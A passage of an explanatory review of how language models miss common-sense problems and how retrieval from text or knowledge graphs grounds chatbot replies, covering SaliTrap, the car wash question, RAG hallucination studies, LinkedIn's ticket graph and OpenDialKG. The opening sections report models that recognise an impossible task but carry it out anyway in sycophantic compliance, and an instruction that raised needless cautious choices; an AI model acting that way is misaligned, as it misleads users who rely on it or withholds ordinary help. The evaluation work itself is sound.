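The models failed in different ways. GLM-5.1 missed the problem slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7, but when it noticed the problem, it usually did the task anyway. DeepSeek-R1 mostly failed to mention a problem. Wu and colleagues state that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but their calculation leaves out the responses where it recognised the trap and declined. Including those responses lowers the rate to about 62%, based on the figures in their table.

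The three published rates also add up to nearly 100%, which leaves almost no responses for the CoT Hijacked label. For Claude Opus 4.7 they total 99.4%, yet other figures in the paper imply that about 12% of its responses had that label. Some responses must have been counted under two headings, so small differences between models mean little.

The rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that made models fail. Their program tried draft questions on four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). If the model noticed the problem in a draft, the program rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. Drafts that the model failed could go into the test. Few people would ask how to carry sand in a funnel, and many who did would make the problem easier to see. The selection may also have made the test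 harder for those four models than for the other eight.

### Asking again without the task

A model that plans the sand deliveries may not know that funnels leak, or it may know and not use the fact. To find out which, Wu and colleagues went back to the Sycophantic Compliance responses of four models and asked again in three ways. The first added a hint that the task might be impossible. The second said outright that the question contained a trap. The third removed the landscaper, the trips and the prices, and asked only whether the impossible step could work. The table shows how often each model now gave a Strict Pass:

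| How the researchers asked again | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a hint | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Mentioning the trap | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Impossible step alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that this is "a failure of elicitation, not competence", meaning that the models have the knowledge but the wording of the task keeps them from using it. This follow-up can't establish that for all the failures, because it covered only responses in which the model had already pointed out the problem and so had the knowledge. The knowledge might be missing in the Hard Fails, which were almost four times as common for DeepSeek-R1.

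In another experiment, which does cover the Hard Fails, they put an instruction before every question telling the model to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable. Hard Fails dropped from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models could evidently spot most of the problems they had passed over, but they often went ahead anyway. With the instruction, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%.

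Every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The instruction may have made the models better at spotting impossible tasks, or only more likely to object. Li and colleagues' pairs distinguish these effects, and their results are discouraging. They tried three instructions of this sort on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations clearly widened the difference between the two versions, by four points. Another instruction, which asked the model to imagine that the most important item was unavailable, raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of needlessly choosing the cautious option by 31 points.

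### Making the model state its goal first

Jo came to the car wash question while developing a program that coaches people for job interviews. The program had answered "drive" when other chatbots said "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions was responsible. In the February study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question, now with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions:

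| Instructions | Recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| Adviser, plus the STAR steps | 17 of 20 |
| Adviser, STAR steps and facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a format job candidates use to structure their answers. It gave the model no new information but made it write down the task before recommending anything. The task was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and about getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The model writes its answer one word at a time, so once it has written "get your car to the car wash", "drive" is much more likely to come next.

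By early March the coaching program was recommending walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) compared the short STAR instructions with the program's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines and still contained the same four steps. With the short version, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 further trials. With the full version, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another.

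Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and recommended driving.

This explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't test it by removing the answer-first instructions or moving the STAR steps. The full instructions also had the model play a candidate in a job interview, which may have affected its answers in other ways. Jo also didn't try Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so the steps may not fully explain its perfect score. Both studies used one question and one family of models. The second study's settings also turned off extended reasoning, which would have let the model work through the problem before answering.

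### How newer models do

The two strongest models in Wu and colleagues' study came out in April 2026, and newer ones make fewer elementary mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models in the autumn on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original.

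The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%.

A small error rate matters more when a model has to be right every time. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each of 16 independent answers, it would get all of them right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The five models did much better because their mistakes clustered on a few questions. Usually only one question in a group caused errors, and it was often the same one for models from different companies.

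Of the 18 models' wrong answers, 73% came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects that partly hide each other. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a crucial detail changed. This is similar to the car wash mistake, where the model follows a common pattern (short distances are for walking) despite the details of the question.

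The exam is a rough guide to common sense, because only four of its 136 groups test everyday physical reasoning, such as what gravity does to an object. On those four, letting models reason for longer raised the consistent score by an average of 13.8 points, compared with 1.9 points for counting objects in images.

It is also hard to say how much models have improved since SaliTrap. GPT-5.5, which avoided 45.5% of the traps there, got 84.5% of these questions right on a single try and scored 51.7% for consistency, far below GPT-6.2 Astra. But Kelly and colleagues had used GPT-5.5, among other models, to find questions that cause mistakes. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target them directly.

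Some of the newest models still fail to act on facts they have. *EnigmaForge* (2026) tests whether models can piece together the facts of an invented world and then take the action the situation requires. In one condition the instructions state the problem, and in the other the model has to work out from the story that there is one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the second-best score for recovering facts, at 0.919 out of 1, but succeeded in only 22.0% of the tasks with an unstated problem, which put it fourteenth. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of those tasks, the same rate as it had overall. Three models succeeded in fewer than 5%. Invented worlds differ from everyday life, but as with the car wash question, the model has to see that something it knows matters.

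The original question has become a poor test of that step because models can now look up the answer. On a later page from Opper, which published Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommends taking the car and mentions the car wash test in its explanation.

### What outside knowledge could add

Mathur and Singh proposed using a knowledge graph to supply missing common sense. Jo tried something similar on a small scale in a February study. In one set of instructions, Jo stated that the user, Sarah, was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model could have inferred from this that walking would leave the car behind, but it recommended driving in only six of 20 trials, compared with 17 when given the STAR steps, which contained no facts about the car.

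Added facts can help when they supply the missing condition. Sarah's profile gave the car's location, but not the fact that the car had to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues added such missing conditions, for example a clause stating that a couch was far too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric, this raised correct choices by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. These three models had missed such conditions most often. The other models gained at most seven points, since most of them had little room to improve.

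That condition is hard to find among everything else in a knowledge graph. Young and colleagues' lookup retrieved about 150 triples for a typical tweet. For the car wash question, a similar search could return facts about petrol, soap and walking as well as any fact about where a car has to be. Picking out the relevant triple would take most of the reasoning that the models fail to do.

A better remedy for unused common sense is to have the model work out the goal, and what it requires, before it answers. That can't help with facts the model has never had, such as whether a particular car wash is open on a Monday, which it has to look up.

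## Looking facts up in text or in a graph: restaurant tips and support tickets

One of the first neural chatbots that could look things up used restaurant tips. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who writes that they are going to Kusakabe, a restaurant, that night. A typical neural chatbot replies "Have a great time!", while a person who knows the place replies that they'll love it and recommends a dish.

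Conversations on Twitter rarely say much about any one restaurant, so the researchers, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1.1 million tips that customers had left on Foursquare, a service for finding and reviewing places. They call these tips "facts", but any of them may be wrong.

### From a restaurant's name to a reply

The program finds the subject of a message by looking for an exact match with a business's Twitter handle, such as @pizzalibretto. When the handle or a matching hashtag appears in the message, the program collects the tips about that business. A handle belongs to one business, so the program can't mix up two places the way an agent might mix up two libraries, but it finds nothing when someone only describes the place.

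Some businesses have as many as 10,000 tips. The program compares the words in the message with those in each tip, giving rarer words more weight, and keeps the ten closest.

One network then reads the conversation and compresses it into a list of numbers, u. A second part of the model turns each tip into two lists, m for matching it with the conversation and c for its content. The model combines them in three steps:

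- score of tip i = u · mᵢ, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results
- weight of tip i, pᵢ = e^(score of tip i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tips
- new summary = u + p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Suppose there are only two tips, one about pizza crust, which has a score of 2, and one about parking, which has a score of 0. Their weights are 88% and 12%, so the summary contains mostly the crust tip. A third network starts from this summary and writes the reply.

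Because the model retrieves the tips instead of storing them in its weights, it can discuss a restaurant that opened after its training if someone has written tips about it. But its vocabulary is limited to the 50,000 most common words in the conversations, so it can't mention a new dish with an unusual name.

Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained the model on 23 million general Twitter conversations, which taught it small talk, and a million that mentioned a business with tips. To see what the tips contributed, they also trained a version on the same conversations without tips, and another that practised reproducing the tips themselves. In each of 500 conversations, seven people compared a version's reply with one from a plain chatbot trained only on the general conversations. A score of 0.5 means that they had no overall preference:

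| Version | BLEU | More informative | More appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 0.55 | – | – |
| With conversations about businesses, no tips | 0.80 | 0.499 | 0.470 |
| With the same conversations and tips | 1.08 | 0.521 | 0.505 |
| Trained to reproduce tips | 0.48 | 0.522 | 0.463 |

The tips made replies more informative, which the conversations about businesses alone did not. But the gain was small, with a score of 0.521, and the gain in appropriateness could be due to chance. Almost half of the BLEU improvement came from the extra conversations. The test also suited the method, because the researchers had selected conversations in which the real reply contained useful information.

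The judges rated how informative each reply was, but nobody checked whether it was true. One version answered a complaint about a burger restaurant's vegetarian options with "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!", apparently because it had used a tip about a clothes shop. Another reply combined two customers' opinions, calling a restaurant one of its favourite places and then describing the service as lackluster.

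### Web search in a customer service contest

Mathur and Singh concluded that web search had made the replies of Long and colleagues' customer service system more informative. However, they compared the system's rating only with a baseline from the contest described in *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6* (Hori and Hori, 2017), and it compares less favourably with the other entries.

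The contestants trained on about 888,000 Twitter conversations between companies and their customers, and wrote replies for 2,000 others. Ten people rated each reply from 1 to 5, with a single score for naturalness, informativeness and appropriateness together. Long and colleagues entered several systems, and only one used the web:

| Source of the replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 3.3638 |
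| Long and colleagues, with web search | 3.3919 |
| Long and colleagues, plain network | 3.4503 |
| Long and colleagues, more varied training data | 3.5239 |
| Best system in the contest | 3.5396 |
| The companies' real replies | 3.7245 |

The team's plain network scored higher than its network with web search. The two also differed in design, so the search results may not have caused the lower score, but the comparison doesn't show that they helped. The contest's best system used no outside facts and chose its replies with a version of the mutual information score that Li and colleagues had proposed to reduce replies like "I don't know".

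Looking up facts could do little to help a system in this contest. Hori and Hori had replaced web addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses in the tweets with placeholders because a model could hardly ever predict them, though customers often need these details. The raters also tended to prefer supportive, sympathetic replies, which a search engine can't improve much.

### Wikipedia and false statements

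Facts matter more in a conversation about a particular subject. For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), pairs of people chatted about topics ranging from e-books to toga parties, and one person in each pair could consult Wikipedia. Human raters then chatted with models trained on these conversations and rated the models out of 5.

Wikipedia passages raised the rating of a model that wrote its own replies from 2.11 to 2.92. The rating of a model that picked its replies from a list rose much less, from 3.33 to 3.43, probably because people had written those replies and they already made sense. The first model produced sentences such as "cookies are made of flour, oil, oil, and oil" when it had no Wikipedia passages, and tended to copy long stretches of the articles when it did.

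Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, used the same conversations to measure false statements. A *hallucination* is a fluent statement that a model makes up. In one of their examples, GPT-3 described Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, as a former Go champion.

Their program turns the conversation into an embedding and searches all of Wikipedia for the passages with the closest embeddings. It then passes them to BART, a pretrained model with 400 million weights. They tried several ways for BART to use the passages, including these two:

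- **RAG-Token** calculates the next word separately for each passage, then averages the probabilities, giving more weight to passages that match the conversation better.
- **FiD-RAG** reads each passage separately alongside the conversation, then writes the reply with all of them in view.

The first method can mix up facts. Suppose the conversation is about the footballer Thierry Henry, and the search gives a weight of 0.6 to a passage about him and 0.4 to one about an older player. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each player's birth year when it reads that player's passage, Henry's real year gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the other player's year gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model may well pick the wrong year after writing something true about Henry.

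Researchers in the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each system, on topics that had not come up in training:

| System | Passages | Contains something false | Contains correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

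Every system with retrieval made far fewer false statements than BART alone. With 25 passages instead of five, the rate of false statements more than doubled for FiD-RAG. It also rose for RAG-Token, but that increase could easily be chance in a sample of 100. The extra passages seem to have given the model more material to mix up. Replies based on Wikipedia were slightly less engaging, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some systems sticking too closely to the passages.

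The source can also be out of date. Without retrieval, BART wrote that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave his correct birth year, 1977, but called him the manager of Monaco, a job he had left since the copy of Wikipedia it searched was made.

In a conversation, the program also has to work out what to search for. One speaker mentions Elvis Presley, and the other later asks, "Which one of his songs is your favorite?" A search based on that message alone would not include his name. Shuster and colleagues found that searching with only the last message did much worse on every measure than searching with the whole conversation. Some later agents also decide whether to search, as the chatbot in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) does before each reply.

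### LinkedIn's graph of support tickets

Shuster and colleagues noted that searching plain text already worked better than methods that used the links between Wikipedia articles. A graph is more likely to help when the documents have a regular structure, as support tickets do. A ticket records one customer's problem and what support staff did about it. Staff often resolve a new ticket by finding an old one about the same problem.

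*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graphs for Customer Service Question Answering* (Xu et al., 2024) describes a system that LinkedIn built for its own support team. An ordinary text search cuts each ticket into fixed-length passages, so an error's description may end up in a different passage from its solution. It also ignores the connections between tickets.

LinkedIn's system turns each ticket into a small tree. The ticket is at the top, with branches for parts such as the summary, the cause and the solution. Simple rules handle the parts that already have a fixed format, and a language model sorts the rest of the text into the right branches. The program then links the trees to each other. Some links come from the support staff, who may have marked one ticket as a copy of another, and the program adds others between tickets whose titles have similar embeddings. The resulting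 graph might contain triples like these:

- (ticket 12, has summary, login fails after e-mail change)
- (ticket 12, has solution, clear the old address and send a new link)
- (ticket 12, similar to, ticket 31)

Suppose someone asks how to fix a login that stopped working after a customer changed their e-mail address. The system answers in four steps:

1. A language model sorts the question into the same parts as a ticket. Here it finds a summary (the login stopped working after the change) and notes that the person wants a solution.
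2. The program compares the embedding of each part with the same part of every ticket and adds up the similarities. A ticket that scores 0.9 on the summary and 0.7 on the description gets 1.6, and ranks above one that scores 0.8 and 0.3.
3. The language model writes a database query that starts at the best ticket and follows the "has solution" link. If the query fails, the system goes back to text search.
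4. The language model writes an answer from what the query returned.

Xu and colleagues compared this with text search, using the same language model and embeddings for both. They measured *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct result for each question, so a correct ticket in first place earns 1 and one in second place earns 0.5. Text search scored 0.522 and the graph scored 0.927. Answers produced with the graph also overlapped more with the reference answers, by 32 points on BLEU's 100-point scale.

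This is a large gain, but Xu and colleagues don't give the number of test questions. The text search had neither the separate parts nor the links between tickets, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two helped. Matching a summary with a summary might account for most of the gain, and a system could do that with an ordinary table.

LinkedIn's support team used the system for about six months. Xu and colleagues randomly split the team into a group that used it and a group that kept working by hand. The median time to resolve an issue was five hours with the system and seven without, a reduction of 28.6%. This is good evidence that the system saves time, but not that the graph is responsible. The group working by hand had no automatic search, and a chatbot with plain text search might have saved them as much time.

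### Graph and text on the same questions

Most documents aren't divided into parts the way a support ticket is, but Microsoft's GraphRAG makes a graph from ordinary text. RAG stands for *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means giving a model retrieved material before it answers. A language model reads the documents and records the things they mention as nodes and the relations between them as links. A program then groups closely linked nodes into communities, and the language model writes a summary of each one.

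GraphRAG can search this material in two ways. A local search starts from the things the question names and collects what is linked to them, while a global search uses the community summaries.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) compares both with plain text search on questions that need information from several documents. The table shows the share of correct answers for each kind of question. Some questions can't be answered from the documents, and the correct response to those is to say so.

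| Kind of question | Text search | Graph, local search | Graph, global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what several documents refer to | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
| Comparing documents | 57.6% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| Order of events | 30.7% | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| No answer in the documents | 96.0% | 80.1% | 19.3% |
| All questions | 67.0% | 69.0% | 64.4% |

The overall scores are close, but both graph searches did about 20 points better than text search on questions about time, such as whether a library changed its opening hours before or after it hired a new director. Text search can easily find a passage about one event and miss the other.

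The graph did worst on questions that the documents couldn't answer, where the right response was to say so. With global search, the system invented or guessed an answer to about four in five of these questions. A graph search nearly always returns something on the subject, which may lead the model to answer anyway. For an agent that talks to customers, this weakness could matter more than better results on questions about time.

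Many questions need only one fact. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that plain text search did as well as or better than graph methods on these questions, and suggested that the graph methods' extra processing adds redundant material. Results were mixed for creative writing tasks based on novels. RAPTOR, which arranges passages in a tree of summaries, was the most faithful to its sources, scoring 70.9%. Text search covered more of the relevant evidence, but still only 40.0% of it.

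Some reported gains for graphs may also come from the way researchers measure them. According to *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025), evaluations often have a language model compare two systems' answers and pick the better one, and earlier studies always put the same system's answer first. If the judge tends to favour the first answer, that system wins too often. When the questions come from public sets, the model answering them may have seen them and their answers during training, so it may answer correctly without the search.

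*Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering for E-Commerce Customer Support* (2025) describes a system for online shops that searches a graph and a text archive at the same time for each question. The system doesn't have to predict which source suits the question, but its model has more material to sort through. Extra material made FiD-RAG less accurate in Shuster and colleagues' test.

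### Following links to an answer

Graphs have the clearest advantage on questions whose answer lies several links away. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the state capital where the major export is Apple trees?" A search of Freebase goes from apple trees to an export record, then to Washington State, and then to its capital, Olympia. The export record also links to other places, which the model has to rule out. With text, the model would need either a single passage that mentions both the apple trees and the capital, or two searches in the right order.

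Sun and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to do this by itself. Its one tool takes a list of nodes and returns the triples attached to them. A much larger model first produced example searches on a live copy of Freebase, using as a guide the database query that came with each training question and led to its answer. The small model then learned from the searches that ended in the right answer.

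It then practised without the guide and received a reward for each attempt:

reward = g × c × f

Here g is 1 if the model searched at least once and gave its answer in the required form, and c is 1 if the answer was exactly right. Each is otherwise 0, and if either is 0, so is the reward. The factor f starts at 1 and falls with each search beyond a set number. If the limit were four searches and the penalty 0.1 for each extra one, a correct answer after six searches would earn 0.8. The requirement to search keeps the model from answering from the knowledge stored in its parameters.

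The small model did better on three sets of questions than every compared system that prompted a large model without further training. It also learned to use fewer searches. But Sun and colleagues matched each thing in the question to its node beforehand, so the model never had to decide which Washington or which library someone meant. Every training question also had an answer the search could reach, and the reward gave the model no reason to learn to report that the graph lacked an answer.

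### The cost of building a graph

A text search needs an embedding for each passage, which a small model can calculate quickly. GraphRAG also has a language model read every document and write out its contents as triples. For 100,000 tickets of 1,000 words each, the model would read 100 million words before anyone asked a question, and it would have to reread any ticket that staff changed. It may also misread some tickets, and a wrong triple stays in the graph until someone finds it.

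LinkedIn had an advantage because its tickets already contained some of the structure and staff had linked some of them. Sun and colleagues avoided building a graph by using Freebase, but they still had to produce examples and train a separate model for each of their three sets of questions. A shop with a few pages of opening hours and return policies would probably gain nothing from a graph, since most questions would concern a single fact.

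### When links are missing

No graph is complete, and the effect of the gaps depends on what a system uses the graph for. In *Rethinking conversational recommender systems*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Li (2024) tested four systems that recommend films during a conversation. Their graphs link films to details such as directors, actors and genres. Li removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the links at random and retrained the systems on three sets of conversations.

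Removing links did not consistently make the recommendations or replies worse, and the size of the gaps showed no clear pattern. Adding more of the graph didn't reliably help either. Li included nodes one, two or three links away from the things people had mentioned, and the best distance varied with the conversations and the measure.

One possible reason is that a recommender can use any of several links. If a film has five links and each has a 50% chance of removal, the chance that at least one survives is 97%. Answering a question like the one about apple trees requires every link on the path, and a path of two links survives only 25% of the time. Another possibility is that these recommenders learned mostly from the conversations and used the graph very little, in which case the result is weak evidence about graphs. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that a question-answering system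 can lose half its links without harm.

Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove a limit that applies to any such system. Their example is the question of when the team whose mascot is Lou Seal last won baseball's World Series. One link connects Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants, and another connects the Giants to 2014. Suppose the search returns only the first link.

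A strict rule that accepts only answers supported by the retrieved links would reject 2014, although 2014 is right. A looser rule that also accepts unsupported answers would let 2014 through, but also 2012. No rule based only on the retrieved links can keep every true answer and reject every false one. A search could return the same links in two worlds, with a missing claim true in one and false in the other. The rule would make the same decision in both, so it would be wrong in one of them. A better search algorithm or a larger model can't recover the difference from those links.

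Li and Song propose lowering the probability of unsupported answers without ruling them out. Each candidate answer gets a penalty, E, which is larger the less it agrees with the graph:

new probability ∝ model's probability × e^(−λE)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ sets how much the graph counts. Suppose the model gives 2014 a probability of 0.6, 2012 a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.1 to an answer that makes Lou Seal another team's mascot, which contradicts a link in the graph. If the penalty is 1 for each unsupported answer and 3 for the contradicted one, and λ is 1, the new probabilities are 66%, 33% and 1%. The penalty almost eliminates the third answer but leaves 2014 twice as probable as 2012, because the retrieved links contain nothing that distinguishes the two.

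This is a theoretical proposal, and Li and Song did not test it on a working system. It is useful in practice because it distinguishes claims that the graph contradicts from claims that it doesn't cover. If a graph of library hours has no entry for Monday, the library may be closed that day, or someone may have forgotten to enter the hours. In such a case, Li and Song recommend that the system search again, check another source or decline to answer.

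## OpenDialKG: following a graph of facts through a conversation

A chatbot using a graph of facts for small talk has no set end point, unlike a search for the capital of the state that exports apple trees, which can stop at Olympia. Someone who says they like *Iron Man* might enjoy hearing about its star, its director or a similar film, and the chatbot has to choose. For *OpenDialKG*, Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded which facts people choose in conversation and trained a model to make similar choices.

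### Conversations that come with a path

Researchers at Facebook paired up online workers. One worker received a subject, such as a film or an athlete, and started a conversation about it. The other saw a list of facts from Freebase, each one or two links away from that subject. This worker chose whichever fitted most naturally and wrote a reply around it. When a message brought up something new, the program added facts about it to the list.

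The workers produced 15,673 conversations of about six messages each, on films, books, sport and music. The graph behind them has about 1.2 million triples. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, count about 12,000 conversations that have the chosen triples attached. They also print an example that runs from *Iron Man* to its star, Robert Downey Jr., then to *Zodiac*, his co-star Jake Gyllenhaal, *End of Watch* and its writer, David Ayer. These triples connect the names:

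- (Iron Man, starred actors, Robert Downey Jr.)
- (Zodiac, starred actors, Robert Downey Jr.)
- (Zodiac, starred actors, Jake Gyllenhaal)
- (End of Watch, starred actors, Jake Gyllenhaal)
- (End of Watch, written by, David Ayer)

The paths show what people pick from a list, which may differ from what they would have mentioned unprompted. *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020) found the path annotations incomplete in most of the conversations.

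### Choosing what to mention next

Moon and colleagues' model, DialKG Walker, predicts which node the next message should mention and the path that leads there. It doesn't write the message. The model first converts the names in the latest message, the message itself and the earlier messages into lists of numbers, and combines them. Then it moves through the graph one link at a time. At each step it gives a weight to every kind of link, according to how well that kind suits the conversation, and scores each node it could move to:

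score = h · e + a · r

Here h is the model's current state, which reflects the conversation and the steps so far, and e is the embedding of the candidate node. The list a is the sum of the embeddings of all the link types, each multiplied by its weight, and r is the embedding of the link that leads to this candidate. The dot means the same as in the formula for restaurant tips.

Suppose the speakers have discussed *Iron Man*, and one has just said that Robert Downey Jr. is a favourite. With invented numbers, three of the nodes next to his might compare like this:

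| Candidate | Link | h · e | a · r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zodiac | starred in | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Iron Man | starred in | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| New York | born in | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The model ranks both films above the actor's birthplace because of the kind of link, and *Zodiac* above the film the speakers have already covered because of the state of the conversation. It can stop there or take another step, for example to Jake Gyllenhaal. It never has to score the thousands of nodes that no short path reaches. Giving a language model the whole graph was not feasible at the time. *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (2022) estimated that writing it out as text would take at least a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

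The model learned to score the nodes and links on the workers' paths above randomly chosen alternatives. Moon and colleagues then measured how often what a person mentioned next was the model's first guess, or among its top five or 25. For comparison, they adapted Tri-LSTM, the ConceptNet chatbot, to choose facts from Freebase.

| Model | First guess | First five | First 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-LSTM | 3.2% | 22.6% | 56.2% |
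| Plain network that generates a path | 3.1% | 29.7% | 60.2% |
| DialKG Walker, names only | 10.7% | 32.0% | 57.4% |
| DialKG Walker, names and text | 13.2% | 35.3% | 62.2% |

The walker's first guess was right about four times as often as the others', but its lead nearly disappeared when each was allowed 25 guesses. It kept most of its advantage when it was given only the names, without the conversation's text, so the advantage seems to come mainly from learning which kinds of link people tend to follow.

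The walker's first guess is right 13% of the time, but this figure understates how often the guess is suitable, because several facts can suit the same conversation. When one speaker named *Vanishing Girls* as a favourite book by Lauren Oliver, the real reply mentioned her novel *Requiem*. The walker followed the same links, from the book to its author to another of her books, but arrived at *Annabel*, which the test counts as an error. For the same conversation, Tri-LSTM proposed the year 2015.

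The gap was smaller when people judged the paths. Raters read 250 unfinished conversations and picked the paths that would continue them most naturally. DialKG Walker produced 38.6% of their top choices, the plain network 31.5% and Tri-LSTM 30.8%. The figures add up to more than 100% because two models sometimes proposed the same path.

The links it learned also carried over unevenly to new subjects. After training only on films, the walker correctly named the next item in a conversation about music on its first guess 5.3% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the plain network. With 25 guesses, the plain network did better, at 49.4% to the walker's 38.0%.

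A name such as *Zodiac* gives the model that writes the reply very little information to use. *Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Explainable Reasoning over Augmented Graphs* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2019) therefore attaches sentences, such as viewers' comments, to a graph of facts about films. Its model also walks through the graph, but it learns from a reward of 1 for ending at the right node and 0 otherwise. In the paper's film conversations, people's replies used 27,586 of the sentence nodes and only 2,620 of the fact nodes. That doesn't prove that people prefer sentences, since the writers had to copy or adapt background text.

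### Repairing wrong names

The model that writes the reply can also get the facts wrong, even when it has the right triples. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG and had people check 1,500 of its replies against the graph. When the model always took the most probable next word, 21% of replies contained something the graph didn't support, and 10% were generic. When it sampled from the 20 most probable words, which makes replies more varied but gives the model more chances to name the wrong thing, 40% contained something unsupported and 5% were generic.

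The training conversations may have contributed to this. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the replies people wrote for OpenDialKG contained names that appeared neither in the conversation nor next to its subject in the graph. A model that imitates these replies learns to add such names too.

Neural Path Hunter corrects a reply after another model has written it, in three steps:

1. A network called a critic flags names that the graph doesn't support. It learned to do this from real replies that the researchers had spoiled, either by substituting another name of the same type or by swapping the two ends of a triple, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".
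2. The program blanks out the flagged names and uses the surrounding words to calculate an embedding for what belongs in each blank.
3. It compares that embedding with the nodes near the subject of the conversation and copies in the best match.

In one conversation about Roald Dahl's *The Witches*, GPT-2 wrote that Dahl also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. The program replaced those titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

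Dziri and colleagues asked people to judge 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, before and after the repair. The share with unsupported content fell from 97.5% to 56.5%, and the share that people found fluent fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. In a separate sample, the critic found 61% of what people had marked as unsupported and missed the rest.

The repair can only use names from the nearby part of the graph. In a conversation about *Thirteen Reasons Why*, GPT-2 recommended Rick Riordan's *The Sea of Monsters* but named John Green as its author. The critic flagged the wrong name, but the nearby nodes didn't include that book, so the program put in Jay Asher, who wrote *Thirteen Reasons Why*. A program that could leave the blank empty or drop the sentence would have avoided the second mistake.

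### Measuring whether a model uses the fact it has

Larger language models write more fluently than GPT-2 and have more built-in knowledge of films to fall back on. Sheikhi and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek's R1 families. They gave each model the conversation so far and exactly the triples that the person had used, so errors could not come from the search. The models still added information that was not in the triples. In one case, a model treated Julia Roberts as Tom Hanks's wife.

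To measure this, the researchers turned each triple into a question about the model's reply. For (End of Watch, written by, David Ayer), they hid the last part and asked which words in the reply fill X in (End of Watch, written by, X). The 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 picked out the words, and a program compared them with the hidden name using an *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

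Precision is the share of the model's chosen words that belong to the right answer, and recall is the share of the right answer's words that the model chose. If the model gives only "Ayer", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. A reply that names the wrong writer, or no writer, scores 0. The researchers report the average on a scale of 0 to 100 and call this score "attachment".

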